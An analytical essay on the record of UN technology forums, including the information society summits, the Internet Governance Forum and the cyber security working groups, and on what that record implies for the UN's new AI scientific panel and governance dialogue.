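# What earlier UN technology forums achieved and what that predicts for AI

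## The UN forums and how they take decisions

The United Nations has run forums on digital technology since the early 2000s. A summit on the information society met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, and led to a yearly meeting to discuss internet governance. Meanwhile, a series of smaller groups negotiated over how states should behave in cyberspace. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, created a 40-expert scientific panel on artificial intelligence and an annual meeting on AI governance.

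The AI bodies are too young to judge by results, but the older forums have a record of more than twenty years, and governments built the AI bodies from familiar parts: an Assembly resolution, a limited term, a yearly meeting and a report. What the older forums changed, and how much of that to expect again with AI, depends largely on UN procedure.

### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members about it. It approves the organisation's budget, divides the cost among the members, and may set up any subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary. Each state has one vote. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, and most other matters need a simple majority.

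The Assembly cannot legislate. A commission of the Institute of International Law (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, concluded that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their relations with one another. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for students who simulate UN debates, likewise describes Assembly resolutions as recommendations and adds that only the Security Council can adopt binding ones. A government therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring an Assembly resolution on cyber attacks or AI.

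An Assembly text can, however, repeat rules that bind states for some other reason. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which closed five years of cyber talks, states recalled 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms" of responsible behaviour. In the same paragraph they reaffirmed that international law, the Charter in particular, applies to the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers and networks). A norm is a shared expectation about how states or others should behave, and it may or may not have legal force. These 11 norms have none, but the Charter is a treaty that bound its members long before any cyber group met.

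Recommendations can also slowly contribute to law. Article 13 of the Charter makes the Assembly responsible for encouraging the "progressive development of international law", and the Institute of International Law's commission accepted that the Assembly's recommendations may contribute to this. But states have to make the law themselves, by signing a treaty or by changing their conduct out of a sense of legal duty.

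A technology forum's mandate is the General Assembly text that sets what it may do and for how long. The UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for almost any request for action adopted by an intergovernmental UN body. UN organs have issued such requests through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946. The mandate of the last cyber working group was to develop norms further, study threats, establish a regular UN dialogue on the subject, and submit a final report to the Assembly in the session that opened in September 2025. The mandates of the two AI bodies exclude military uses.

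Time limits on temporary groups have caused trouble, because when a group ends, its supporters must go back to the Assembly for a new mandate. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces uncertainty and some divisive votes to this cycle. Member states have since confirmed, in the General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), that a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully implemented it or its own text ends it, unless states decide otherwise. They also agreed to write review clauses into every new or renewed mandate, and suggested a review every three to five years.

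A mandate does not guarantee new funding. More than 15 per cent of the General Assembly's resolutions in 2024 ordered new activities "within existing resources", and the UN Secretary-General estimates that such resolutions are more than four times as common as in 2000. The resolution that created the AI bodies sets the same condition for their staff support.

### Consensus, votes and unanimity

The Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations guide. Consensus means adoption without a vote because no state formally objects. A single state can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, though the text may still pass by a wide margin.

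According to the UN's own lawyers, a state can dislike part of a text, put its reservations on record, and still let the text pass by consensus. The secretariat of UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, reviewed decades of their advice on this point. Some adoptions "without a vote" reflect even weaker agreement, because delegations simply choose not to block a document they don't feel strongly about.

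The UN's cyber working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) contains nineteen statements on the report from single states, groups of states and the European Union. Australia accepted the report but listed two "major disappointments", one of them the thin treatment of international law. Brazil regretted that the report did not do justice to the discussions on international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Cuba also accepted the report but warned against any attempt to force the idea that humanitarian law applies to cyberspace. The three governments accepted the same text despite incompatible views on a central question, partly because the text did not address that question.

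UNCITRAL records that, according to the UN's lawyers, a recommendation adopted by consensus is exactly as binding as one adopted by vote. The United Nations guide says diplomats still spend weeks seeking consensus because the Assembly cannot compel states to act and must rely on them to carry out what they have agreed to, and states that did not vote for a resolution are less likely to do so. This is plausible, but the guide offers no evidence for it, and the cyber norms cast some doubt on it, since cyber attacks have continued even though every state has accepted the norms.

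Consensus gives each participant a veto. UNCITRAL repeats the familiar complaints that it yields the "lowest common denominator" and that, where no other method is allowed, one participant can block a decision to extract concessions from the others. Any one member of a UN body can ordinarily get around a veto by demanding a vote, unless the body's rules confine it to consensus. The last cyber working group appears to have been confined in this way, since its mandate had it "acting on a consensus basis" and submitting its reports "for adoption by consensus".

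It is much easier to create a UN forum over opposition than to get an agreed result out of one. In December 2018 the General Assembly created two rival cyber bodies by vote. It approved a working group open to all states, proposed by Russia and its allies, by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. It also approved a new closed expert group, sponsored by the United States, by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions, according to Mráz and Filipová. The 46 opponents could not stop the Assembly from creating the open group, but once it existed, a single objector could have stopped its report. The existence of a forum is therefore little evidence of what its members will accept.

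### The forums

Seven forums, or families of forums, matter here. The table gives their dates, their participants and the kind of thing they produce.

| Forum | Dates | Who takes part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) | Summits in 2003 and 2005, reviews in 2015 and 2025 | Governments negotiate; companies, civil society and engineers contribute | Declarations and action plans |
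| Internet Governance Forum (IGF) | Yearly since 2006 | Governments and everyone else with an interest | Discussion and reports, no negotiated rules |
| Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) on cyber security | Six groups, 2004 to 2021 | 15 to 25 government nominees, in private | A consensus report, or none |
| Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs) on cyber security | Two groups, 2019 to 2021 and 2021 to 2025 | All member states | Consensus reports |
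| Global Mechanism on cyber security | Permanent, from 2026 | All member states | Texts by consensus, in five-year cycles |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created in 2025 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | One summary report a year |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yearly from 2026, for up to two days | Governments and other interested parties | A summary by the co-chairs |

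WSIS was a conventional UN summit with unusually wide attendance. Its four main texts, two from Geneva and two from Tunis, set out a vision of an information society open to all and a list of areas for action. The UN General Assembly has reviewed progress every ten years. Companies, engineers and civil society groups contributed to the latest review, and then ministers and heads of delegation adopted the result, the Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

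The IGF came out of the summit, and the UN Secretary-General convened it. It is the most multistakeholder of the forums, with companies, civil society, academics and engineers taking part alongside governments. It does not negotiate. The 2025 review made it a permanent UN forum, and by then more than 170 national, regional and youth meetings had developed around it.

Paul Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, says governments nominate a limited number of experts to a GGE, who usually study a problem behind closed doors for a couple of years and issue a report if they all agree on one. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts four reports from the six cyber groups. The first three groups had 15 experts each, the fourth had 20 and the last two had 25 each, according to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019) by the UN Office for Disarmament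 Affairs (UNODA), which served as their secretariat. Most of the world's governments therefore never took part. The OEWGs opened the negotiation to every member state, and the Global Mechanism has made this open format permanent. Its first full session ran from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), and its thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

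The Panel and the Dialogue originated in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly settled their form in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). "Modalities" is the UN's term for procedural rules, including who may attend and speak.

In the cyber talks, those rules have limited the role of outside organisations. Mráz and Filipová report that states kept the great majority of interested organisations out of the formal sessions of the first OEWG. The Global Mechanism's rules, published by UNODA, allow approved organisations to attend the main sessions and speak in a dedicated slot, but their role is "strictly consultative". A single state can hold up an organisation's approval without giving a reason.

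These forums differ in kind, which limits what their record can show. The IGF does not seek agreement, whereas the GGEs did and two failed to reach it, so the number of adopted texts is not a fair way to compare them. The AI bodies do not closely match the older forums either. The Dialogue partly resembles the IGF, with its open discussion, and partly WSIS, with its ministerial meetings. The Panel is similar in size to a GGE but has little else in common with one, since GGE members were government nominees and Panel members serve as individuals. None of the earlier forums was a scientific panel, so their record is a better guide to the Dialogue than to the Panel.

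### Why governments went to the UN

Developing countries have good reason to favour UN forums. They make up most of the membership, and each has a vote equal to that of the United States or China, while few have much influence in the companies and technical bodies that run digital networks. They also had the most to gain from a summit about access. Just over 15 per cent of the world's people used the internet in 2005. By 2025 the share was 74 per cent, but the UN General Assembly's review put it at 94 per cent in high-income countries and 23 per cent in low-income ones. According to the same review, many developing countries still lack the money, technical staff and institutions to take a full part in digital policy-making. Those that cannot send delegates benefit less from having a vote.

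A second grievance concerned the internet's naming system, which turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 1998 a Californian non-profit organisation, ICANN, had managed it under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve changes to the master list at the top of the system. Governments including those of China and Brazil objected to one country having that power over a global network and wanted an intergovernmental arrangement instead. The United States refused, and the dispute dominated the run-up to Tunis. The IGF was part of the compromise.

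Cyber security reached the UN through the First Committee, the General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament. Russia introduced a draft resolution on information security there in 1998, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), resolutions on the subject have followed every year. States did not agree, however, on what the subject covered. The first Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which met in 2004 and 2005, was still considering whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it, and it ended without a report. A government worried about hostile content may want powers that another government sees as censorship.

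Governments have also disagreed about what the cyber talks should produce. Some, including Cuba, want legally binding obligations. Others, including France and the European Union, backed a permanent programme to help states carry out existing norms.

What the forums changed depends on which of these aims they are judged by. Small states that wanted a seat in the negotiations have had one on cyber security since 2019. Governments that wanted a binding treaty on state behaviour in cyberspace have not got one from the cyber groups in 28 years. Those that wanted to end US control of the naming system saw the US government give up its role in 2016, by its own decision and without a UN vote.

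## How to tell whether a forum produced a durable norm

The United States gave up its role in the internet's domain name system eleven years after the Tunis summit, and it is hard to tell how much the summit contributed. The same is true of many results that people credit to UN forums. The forums' texts are also hard to judge, because a government can accept a sentence, repeat it for twenty years and never act on it.

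### What makes an expectation a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. Breaking a norm, unlike departing from a habit, brings disapproval. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, sets a stricter test, requiring a sense that something ought to happen, a particular actor who ought to do it, and a particular act, all specific enough for an observer to identify a violator. The idea that elections ought to be regulated is only a moral principle because it assigns the duty to nobody. It becomes a norm when it specifies that governments ought to regulate them so that they are free and fair. UN texts often contain shared aims that fail this test because no particular actor has to carry them out. Jurkovich gives the example of sustainable development,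 which international agreements promote without making clear who should do what.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which insisted on keeping land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but felt obliged to explain why. It would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against mines. A state's excuses for breaking a rule may therefore be better evidence of a norm than compliance by a state that has its own reasons to follow the rule.

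Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments, usually working through an organisation such as the Red Cross or the UN. Other governments then follow quickly, mainly because they want to look legitimate and to belong, rather than because anyone at home demands it. Finally, people stop discussing the norm, as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote. The tipping point, when the norm starts to spread quickly, rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, and some 48 more adopted it over the next twenty years. It also matters which states join, since a ban on land mines achieves little without the countries that make them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why the tipping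 point comes when it does, and that many norms never reach it.

Only states that have changed their own law or practice should count toward the one-third mark. The twenty countries counted in 1930 had let women vote, which is much more than not objecting to a text. When the General Assembly adopts a text by consensus, every member accepts it on the same day, so counting acceptance alone would put the norm past the mark immediately.

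Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, applied norm theory to cyberspace and found much of the diplomacy there misdirected. Governments and think tanks treated norms as products and argued over what they should say, as if a good text were enough. Finnemore and Hollis argued that an expectation takes hold only within a particular group of actors, through incentives, persuasion and socialisation, and that its meaning keeps shifting as the group applies it to new cases. It therefore matters who puts a norm forward. The UN has some advantage here because states that identify with it feel some pull from its processes, as Finnemore (2017) noted in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*. Finnemore and Hollis did not promise that a better process would produce norms that work, and thought failure might even be the most common outcome.

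### Five rungs

Scholars disagree on how to measure a norm's strength. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), some examine its legal character and institutions, others compliance with it or how far states agree on it, and they have often reached competing conclusions. No single measure is enough, so it is safer to use them together. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding for a government.

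| Rung | What has happened | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Governments have adopted a text containing the expectation | The text, and any reservations they put on record |
| Reaffirmation | Governments have affirmed it again years later | Later texts that keep the wording or sharpen it, above all after a dispute |
| Adoption | States have written it into law, policy or institutions | Statutes, military doctrine, budgets, staffed offices |
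| Conduct | States mostly act as it requires, even when that is inconvenient | Records of what they did, from sources other than themselves |
| Response | When someone breaks it, others name the offender and act | Public accusations that cite the norm, protests, sanctions |

Each stage needs its own evidence, because success at one does not imply success at the next. The four human rights books that Rousseau (2018) reviewed start from the observation that commitment does not equal compliance. Norms also do not always go through the stages in this order. Women's suffrage began spreading rapidly before any international organisation had written it into its rules.

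A durable norm is one that states still affirm years later, have written into policy or law, and invoke when someone breaks it. Whether states comply with it is a separate question, because they sometimes break even strong norms. But if most states break a norm and nobody objects, it is no longer durable, even if the text remains.

How the offender reacts also matters. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers reject their core claim, but stay robust when challengers dispute only how they apply, as long as the dispute does not become permanent. A government that denies a cyber attack or claims an exception therefore does less harm to the norm than one that rejects the rule itself. Simmons and Jo, in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, would also look beyond governments to the beliefs and actions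 of ordinary people, campaign groups and rebel forces. For digital technology, that means including the companies and engineers who run much of it.

### Where such judgements go wrong

The number of UN documents that state a norm does not show that the norm is durable. Tsagourias, an international lawyer at the University of Sheffield, considers the declarations that international law applies to cyberspace too numerous to recount, and compares them to an architect's plan for a house. An assessment has made the mistake of counting documents if all its evidence for a norm consists of other UN texts. General wording makes this mistake more tempting because it hardly ages. Digital Watch's *Amended WSIS Policy Documents* (2024) replaced three terms in the summit texts of 2003 and 2005, including "information society" with "digital society", and concluded that the texts were still relevant. But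 sentences that fit 2003 and 2024 equally well may not have demanded much of anyone in either year.

Another mistake is to credit a forum with what would have happened anyway. In its 2025 review of the summit, the UN General Assembly applauded the growth of internet use since 2005. But the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), which the UN Secretary-General set up between the summit's two phases, counted close to a billion users in 2004, before governments had agreed anything at Tunis. Companies had a strong commercial reason to sell connections to everyone else. If a trend began before a forum met and did not change afterwards, that is a sign that the forum did not cause it.

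States can comply with an agreed rule even if it hasn't changed what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their agreements, with little enforcement, but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance may only reflect undemanding terms. Consensus probably makes this worse, because any participant can veto stricter terms.

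Evidence that an international norm changed what governments did exists, but it takes work to find. The research on suffrage that Finnemore and Sikkink cite found that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. After 1930 countries did so without such pressure, which suggests that the influence came from abroad. Similar evidence for a UN forum would be a government adopting a rule it had no domestic reason to adopt, and citing the UN text when it did so. Comparing members with non-members, the usual way to isolate an effect, is rarely possible because nearly every state belongs to the UN.

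A third mistake, which makes forums look worse than they are, is to ignore slow effects. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how professions teach their members what to value, and how those members carry these values into government policymaking. During the cleanup of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Repeated joint work may also build trust and change what officials consider normal, even if no one planned it. Training courses and a shared vocabulary could work the same way. Evaluators make this mistake when they judge a forum by its closing document and ignore what its participants did next.

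Slow effects are also easy to claim and hard to disprove, so they need evidence that links them to the forum, such as an official it trained who later drafted the national policy, or a phrase that a ministry took from a UN report for its guidelines. Waiting longer for such effects makes them harder to attribute, because each year adds rival explanations for the same change.

### Achievements other than norms

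A forum may deserve credit even if it produces no norm. It can put a subject on the agenda, so that governments that had ignored it appoint someone to deal with it. It can give officials contacts in other capitals whom they can call during an incident. It can train staff for governments that have few specialists. It can also keep rivals talking when other channels have closed.

Attendance figures don't prove that a forum built working contacts, lasting expertise or a channel between rival governments. Better evidence would be a call made through the forum's contact network during a real incident, trained staff still in post some years later, or a session that went ahead in the middle of a confrontation. These benefits belong in a separate account from the norms, because keeping hostile governments meeting for two decades is useful but does not in itself give them a shared rule.

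WGIG has some claim to having produced a durable norm, because governments still use its definition of Internet governance. An account published by Tudor Rose attributes the group's success to the way its members worked. They held real discussions to understand one another's positions, and they aimed to offer governments a range of options instead of negotiating a compromise.

### A worked example: the Tunis definition

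WGIG's mandate included defining "internet governance", a term that governments understood in very different ways. Its definition covers the principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply "in their respective roles", and that shape the internet's evolution and use.

The definition clearly reached the rung of agreement in 2005, when the World Summit on the Information Society adopted it word for word in its *Tunis Agenda*, which the United Nations presented as the first global agreement on key aspects of internet governance. Agreement was possible partly because the wording did not settle the main dispute. CircleID, a website on internet matters, reported from a presentation of WGIG's findings that they were inconclusive on the roles of the different parties. The Tunis Agenda then gave each side something by recognising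 policy authority as the sovereign right of states and accepting that companies take the lead in day-to-day operations. It also called for "enhanced cooperation" to let all governments carry out their roles on an equal footing, but did not specify what form this would take.

The Tunis definition of internet governance also fully meets the test of reaffirmation. In December 2025, the General Assembly reaffirmed it in paragraph 88 of resolution 80/173, with its substance unchanged. By then it had survived a serious dispute over internet governance. In 2012 governments revised a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, and split over the idea of using it to bring internet governance under that agency. Dozens of states refused to accept the new treaty, as Finnemore and Hollis record. The dispute has continued. Twenty years after Tunis, the 2025 resolution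 reaffirms "enhanced cooperation" and recalls a working group whose task was to recommend how to put it into practice.

WGIG's definition of internet governance only partly meets the test of adoption. The Internet Governance Forum's broad agenda fits the definition, since WGIG insisted that governance went beyond names and addresses. But the Forum probably exists because of the bargain over the naming system, not the definition. The definition also contains nothing for a parliament to enact.

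Conduct cannot show whether WGIG's definition of internet governance became a durable norm. WGIG wanted the definition to be descriptive and analysed existing arrangements before settling on it, so practice matched it from the first day and could hardly stop matching it. A government that leaves the network to private firms fits the definition, and so does one that licenses every provider and filters what they carry, because each can claim to be acting in its proper role.

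For the same reason, the definition cannot be scored on response. It fails Jurkovich's test for a norm because it includes actors but no particular act or duty. The best case for calling it a norm uses Finnemore and Hollis's distinction between regulative norms, which require, forbid or permit something, and constitutive norms, which create new rights or actors. On this reading, the definition gave companies and civil society a recognised place in governing the internet, and a government that shut them out entirely would be going back on its word. This is a real but limited gain in vocabulary, because each government can still decide how small the "respective roles" of companies and civil society should be. Governments have therefore repeated the same words for twenty years without having to change anything they do.

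The same 2025 resolution contains wording that a government could violate. In paragraph 76, member states stressed the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns. The duty applies to all of them, the act is specific, and anyone can see when a country's network is shut down. Unlike the definition, the paragraph passes Jurkovich's test, but it names no offenders.

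## The World Summit on the Information Society, 2001 to 2025

Tunisia proposed the summit in 1998 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), according to AICTO (2025), the Arab states' organisation for information technology. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2001, split the summit into two phases and gave ITU the job of organising it. Governments called the summit mainly out of concern about access, since fewer than one person in 15 used the internet in 2000. The question of who should run the internet arose only during the preparations, but it took up much of the argument.

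### Geneva, 2003

The Geneva phase met from 10 to 12 December 2003 and adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action, both published in ITU's *Outcome Documents* (2005). The plan listed 11 "action lines", or areas of work, and ten targets for 2015, most of them about connecting places such as villages, schools and hospitals.

Only governments negotiated, but according to the United Nations, accredited companies and civil society groups could speak at the preparatory meetings and send in written proposals, which went into the negotiating documents. More than 6,200 people from civil society and more than 4,800 from business attended the Tunis phase.

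Disputes over funding and internet governance nearly prevented agreement on the Geneva texts. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, wanted a new fund to pay for technology in poor countries, but the United States, the European Union and Japan strongly opposed it. Third World Network's *WSIS wraps up to mixed emotions* describes how the two disputes forced negotiators to add extra rounds of talks. The Geneva summit postponed both issues, assigning funding to a task force and internet governance to a working group, each of which had to do preparatory work for the Tunis summit.

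### Who should oversee names and numbers

The dispute over oversight was about the US Department of Commerce's power to approve changes to the root zone file, the master list of the internet's domain name system. In principle, this power let the US government block or remove another country's domain ending, such as Brazil's .br.

The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), or WGIG, had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part as equals and in a personal capacity. It met four times between November 2004 and June 2005. According to Intellectual Property Watch, the United States stayed out to avoid having to agree to the final report. The members listed "unilateral control by the United States Government" first among their priority issues, and they agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. They could not agree on what should replace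 American control, so they offered four models.

| Model | Who would oversee the naming system | What would happen to the US role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, with companies and civil society as advisers | The council would take it over, and ICANN would answer to the council |
| 2 | No new body, though ICANN's existing committee of governments might become stronger | The model does not deal with it |
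| 3 | An International Internet Council led by governments, with others advising | The council could take it over, and ICANN would get a host-country agreement |
| 4 | A committee appointed by a government-led policy council, supervising a reformed ICANN linked to the UN | The committee would take it over |

Models 1, 3 and 4 all required the United States to give up control that it had just refused to give up. CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* notes that the report came right after a US statement that it had no intention of giving up control of the root zone file. The summit could not compel it to, because American control rested on contracts between the Commerce Department and the organisations that ran the system, and no UN text could alter those. Negotiators therefore had to find wording that left the file under US control but still gave the objectors some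 concession. They agreed on the last of the wording on 15 November 2005, the day before the Tunis summit opened, according to the WSIS preparatory committee's record.

### The Tunis compromise

In WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually called the Tunis Agenda, governments accepted that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively". In exchange, critics of American control got a sentence accepting that no government ought to have a larger role than any other in governing the internet across borders, and an assurance that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's national domain. The agenda created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) but gave it no oversight function.

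The remaining piece was "enhanced cooperation", a promise to put governments on an equal footing. It excluded day-to-day technical operations but was to include developing principles for managing critical internet resources, such as names and addresses.

The paragraph on how to begin contains two instructions that support different readings. The UN Secretary-General was to start a process by the end of March 2006, and the "relevant organizations" were also to start a process and report on their performance every year. Governments that wanted a new intergovernmental body could cite the equal footing and the Secretary-General's role, while those that wanted no change could answer that ICANN and similar organisations needed only to cooperate better and report yearly. Both could sign in good faith, because the text did not specify which reading was right, name a body to do the work or define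 success.

Without this ambiguity, governments would probably not have agreed on a chapter on internet governance in 2005, and so there would have been no IGF. But the governments that wanted a larger role had accepted a promise whose meaning their opponents could dispute indefinitely.

### Two working groups, no recommendations

They did dispute it. ITU (2013) was still explaining the term "enhanced cooperation" in a background paper seven years after the process should have begun, and noted that it was generally seen as distinct from the IGF. By then the IGF had met every year, but enhanced cooperation had no agreed form.

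The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which reviews the summit's results every year, convened a working group on the subject in 2013. The group ended in 2014 without reaching agreement (Hill, 2018). The General Assembly asked for another in its 2015 review of the summit. The new group had 22 member states and 20 members from companies, civil society, universities, the technical community and international organisations (UNCTAD, 2018). It worked from 2016 to 2018 and could not agree on a report.

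*Comments regarding the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* (Hill, 2018) gives a member's explanation of the group's disagreement. One camp thought that the existing mechanisms already worked well. Companies and civil society were split over this as well as governments, so including them did not help. This is one participant's account, but it fits the incentives. The group decided by consensus, so members who liked the status quo could keep it without winning the argument.

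States have agreed to enhanced cooperation and reaffirmed it, but it meets none of the other tests for a durable norm. No one can show that any state has adopted it or broken it.

### Dubai, 2012

The same disagreement had come into the open in December 2012, when ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but then withdrew the proposal. The final package still included a non-binding resolution on the internet that repeated the Tunis sentence about an equal role for all governments and encouraged ITU to take an active part. Eighty-nine states signed the treaty at the conference, while 55, including the United States and most of Europe, did not.

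The United States had accepted that sentence seven years earlier in Tunis, in a text that gave no organisation the power to act on it. It seems to have objected in Dubai because the sentence was now attached to a treaty and to an agency that might use it, although the objectors also disliked treaty articles on spam and network security. Consensus in Tunis had allowed governments to agree on words while disagreeing about what they meant. A treaty requires each government to sign or refuse, and the signatures in Dubai showed how large the disagreement was.

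### The handover of 2016

The dispute over the root zone ended outside the UN. In March 2014 the US Department of Commerce announced that it would give up its role in the naming system. In a condition that bore directly on the Tunis dispute, it said it would not accept a plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments that took part in ICANN's work spent two years drafting the plan. The US government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

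ICANN now answers to a body drawn from its own participants, which can reject its budget and remove its directors. Governments advise ICANN and share some of these powers, but they do not supervise it. This arrangement is closest to Model 2 of the four models proposed in 2005, which had no oversight body. The host-country agreement in Model 3 never came about, and ICANN is still subject to US law.

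The outcome satisfied the principle that no single government should be pre-eminent, at least in approving changes. It is doubtful that the summit deserves credit for this. In 1998, before anyone had planned a summit, the US government said it meant to hand the naming system to the private sector within about two years. The 2014 announcement also came nine months after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed the extent of US electronic surveillance, which made American stewardship harder to defend abroad. The best case for the summit is that it kept the objection alive for a decade, and that Washington chose to leave on its own terms before others could set them, as the condition it imposed suggests. If so, the UN dispute influenced the form of the handover more than the decision to make it, and that form was the opposite of what many of the complaining governments had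 wanted.

### The targets for 2015

The summit's original purpose was development, and there are figures on progress toward it. A group of UN agencies and other bodies reviewed the ten Geneva targets in 2014, and ITU's *Conclusions and way forward* (2014) summarizes their findings. ITU's press release, *World Summit on the Information Society up for ten-year review* (2014), called the results "mixed".

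| What the target covered | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Access for more than half the world's people | Almost one mobile subscription per person in 2013, up from one for every five in 2003, but only about 40 per cent of people online |
| Schools | Nearly all connected in rich countries, fewer than 10 per cent in many of the poorest |
| School curricula | In most countries with data, fewer than 10 per cent of teachers trained to teach basic computer skills |
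| Hospitals and health centres | Almost 80 per cent of the countries that replied had connected at least three-quarters of their hospitals |
| Libraries, museums and archives | Most of the 19 countries with data had digitised less than 5 per cent of their national archives |
| Central government | Every government online by 2014, and 70 per cent with a single portal in 2012, up from 26 per cent in 2003 |
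| Radio and television | About 80 per cent of households had a television in 2012, but 42 per cent in Africa |

The reviewers found the targets vague and could not fully establish how they were chosen. Nobody assessed progress worldwide until 2010, and until then few policy-makers paid the targets much attention. By contrast, the governments that adopted the UN's Millennium Development Goals in 2000 asked for yearly progress reports, and an expert group met regularly from 2002 to prepare the data.

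Few ministers knew about the target for the first seven of its twelve years, so it is unlikely to have moved much money, which limits what the summit can claim.

### How much of the growth the summit can claim

After Tunis, the share of the world's people using the internet rose from about 15 to 74 per cent, continuing a trend that began well before the summit. The share grew from less than 7 per cent in 2000 to about 12 per cent in 2003, or roughly two percentage points a year. It rose by about three points a year from 2005 to 2013, and by slightly less than three from 2013 to 2025. One would expect this small acceleration after Tunis as a new technology moves from early users to the majority. It also coincided with the spread of mobile phones, which the targets had not singled out but the 2014 reviewers identified as the main source of growth.

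The UN General Assembly reached much the same view in its 2025 review, resolution 80/173. It attributed the enormous growth in investment to expanding markets, new technical capabilities and new services. It credited public money and development banks mainly with reaching places companies considered unprofitable.

A summit on the digital divide might have made a difference in those places, but the record is weakest there. In 2025, only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet, against 94 per cent in high-income ones, and in some countries the figure was below 20 per cent. Worldwide, it was almost 85 per cent in towns and cities and 58 per cent in the countryside. More than 93 per cent of the world's people now live within reach of a 4G network, so about a fifth of humanity has coverage and does not use it. Price, skills and a lack of content in local languages probably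 explain much of that gap, so better cables alone will not close it.

Some effects are easier to trace to the summit. The chair of the Africa ICT Alliance's advisory council told the General Assembly in 2025 that the summit had inspired the founding of the alliance, a business group that began with six countries in 2012 and now covers more than 40. The Assembly noted that many governments had drawn on the action lines for their national strategies, though it named none. Payne and McDonald (2026), in *Twenty Years On*, go further and credit the summit with helping to create internet governance as a field of policy. McDonald's organisation coordinated civil society groups in the 2025 review, so this is partly a participant's view, but the point is fair, because the subject had no agreed name before Geneva. Although the summit connected few villages, it gave officials a shared vocabulary and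 a place to use it, which was useful.

### The Digital Solidarity Fund

Wade's fund was the summit's most concrete attempt to move money. The 2003 summit rejected the idea, but on its last day Wade, the mayors of Geneva and Lyon, and the president of the province of Turin formed a committee to create the fund anyway, according to ITU. UN News' *Preparations for UN information summit move ahead with agreement on development fund* (2005) reported that delegates preparing for Tunis agreed to a voluntary fund in February 2005. The fund opened in March 2005 as a private foundation under Swiss law, and the Tunis summit welcomed it.

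*The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* (Kapya and Jaston, 2017) explains how the fund was meant to work. A public authority or company that joined would add a clause to its tenders for computer equipment and services, requiring the winning supplier to pay 1 per cent of the contract's value to the fund. Sixty per cent of the money would go to the least developed countries. Joining was voluntary, and most rich countries, which buy the most equipment, did not support the fund. In nearly four years it raised an estimated 6.4 million US dollars, or about a tenth of a cent for each person who was offline in 2005.

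Insiders blamed other factors besides the donors for the Digital Solidarity Fund's failure. Geiger (2009), writing from UNCTAD in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing*, said the fund was a parallel venture that the summit did not create, and that it had spent heavily on Swiss salaries and on publicity for the 1 per cent principle. Daniel Pimienta, a board member, reported in the same exchange that developing countries had provided a substantial part of its money. By then Wade and the fund's new president no longer trusted the 1 per cent principle and wanted to move the fund to Africa. The fund ended in 2009, though the exact date is unclear, because a petition to save it gave January as the closing date of its secretariat, while Pimienta was still describing a cash shortage in April.

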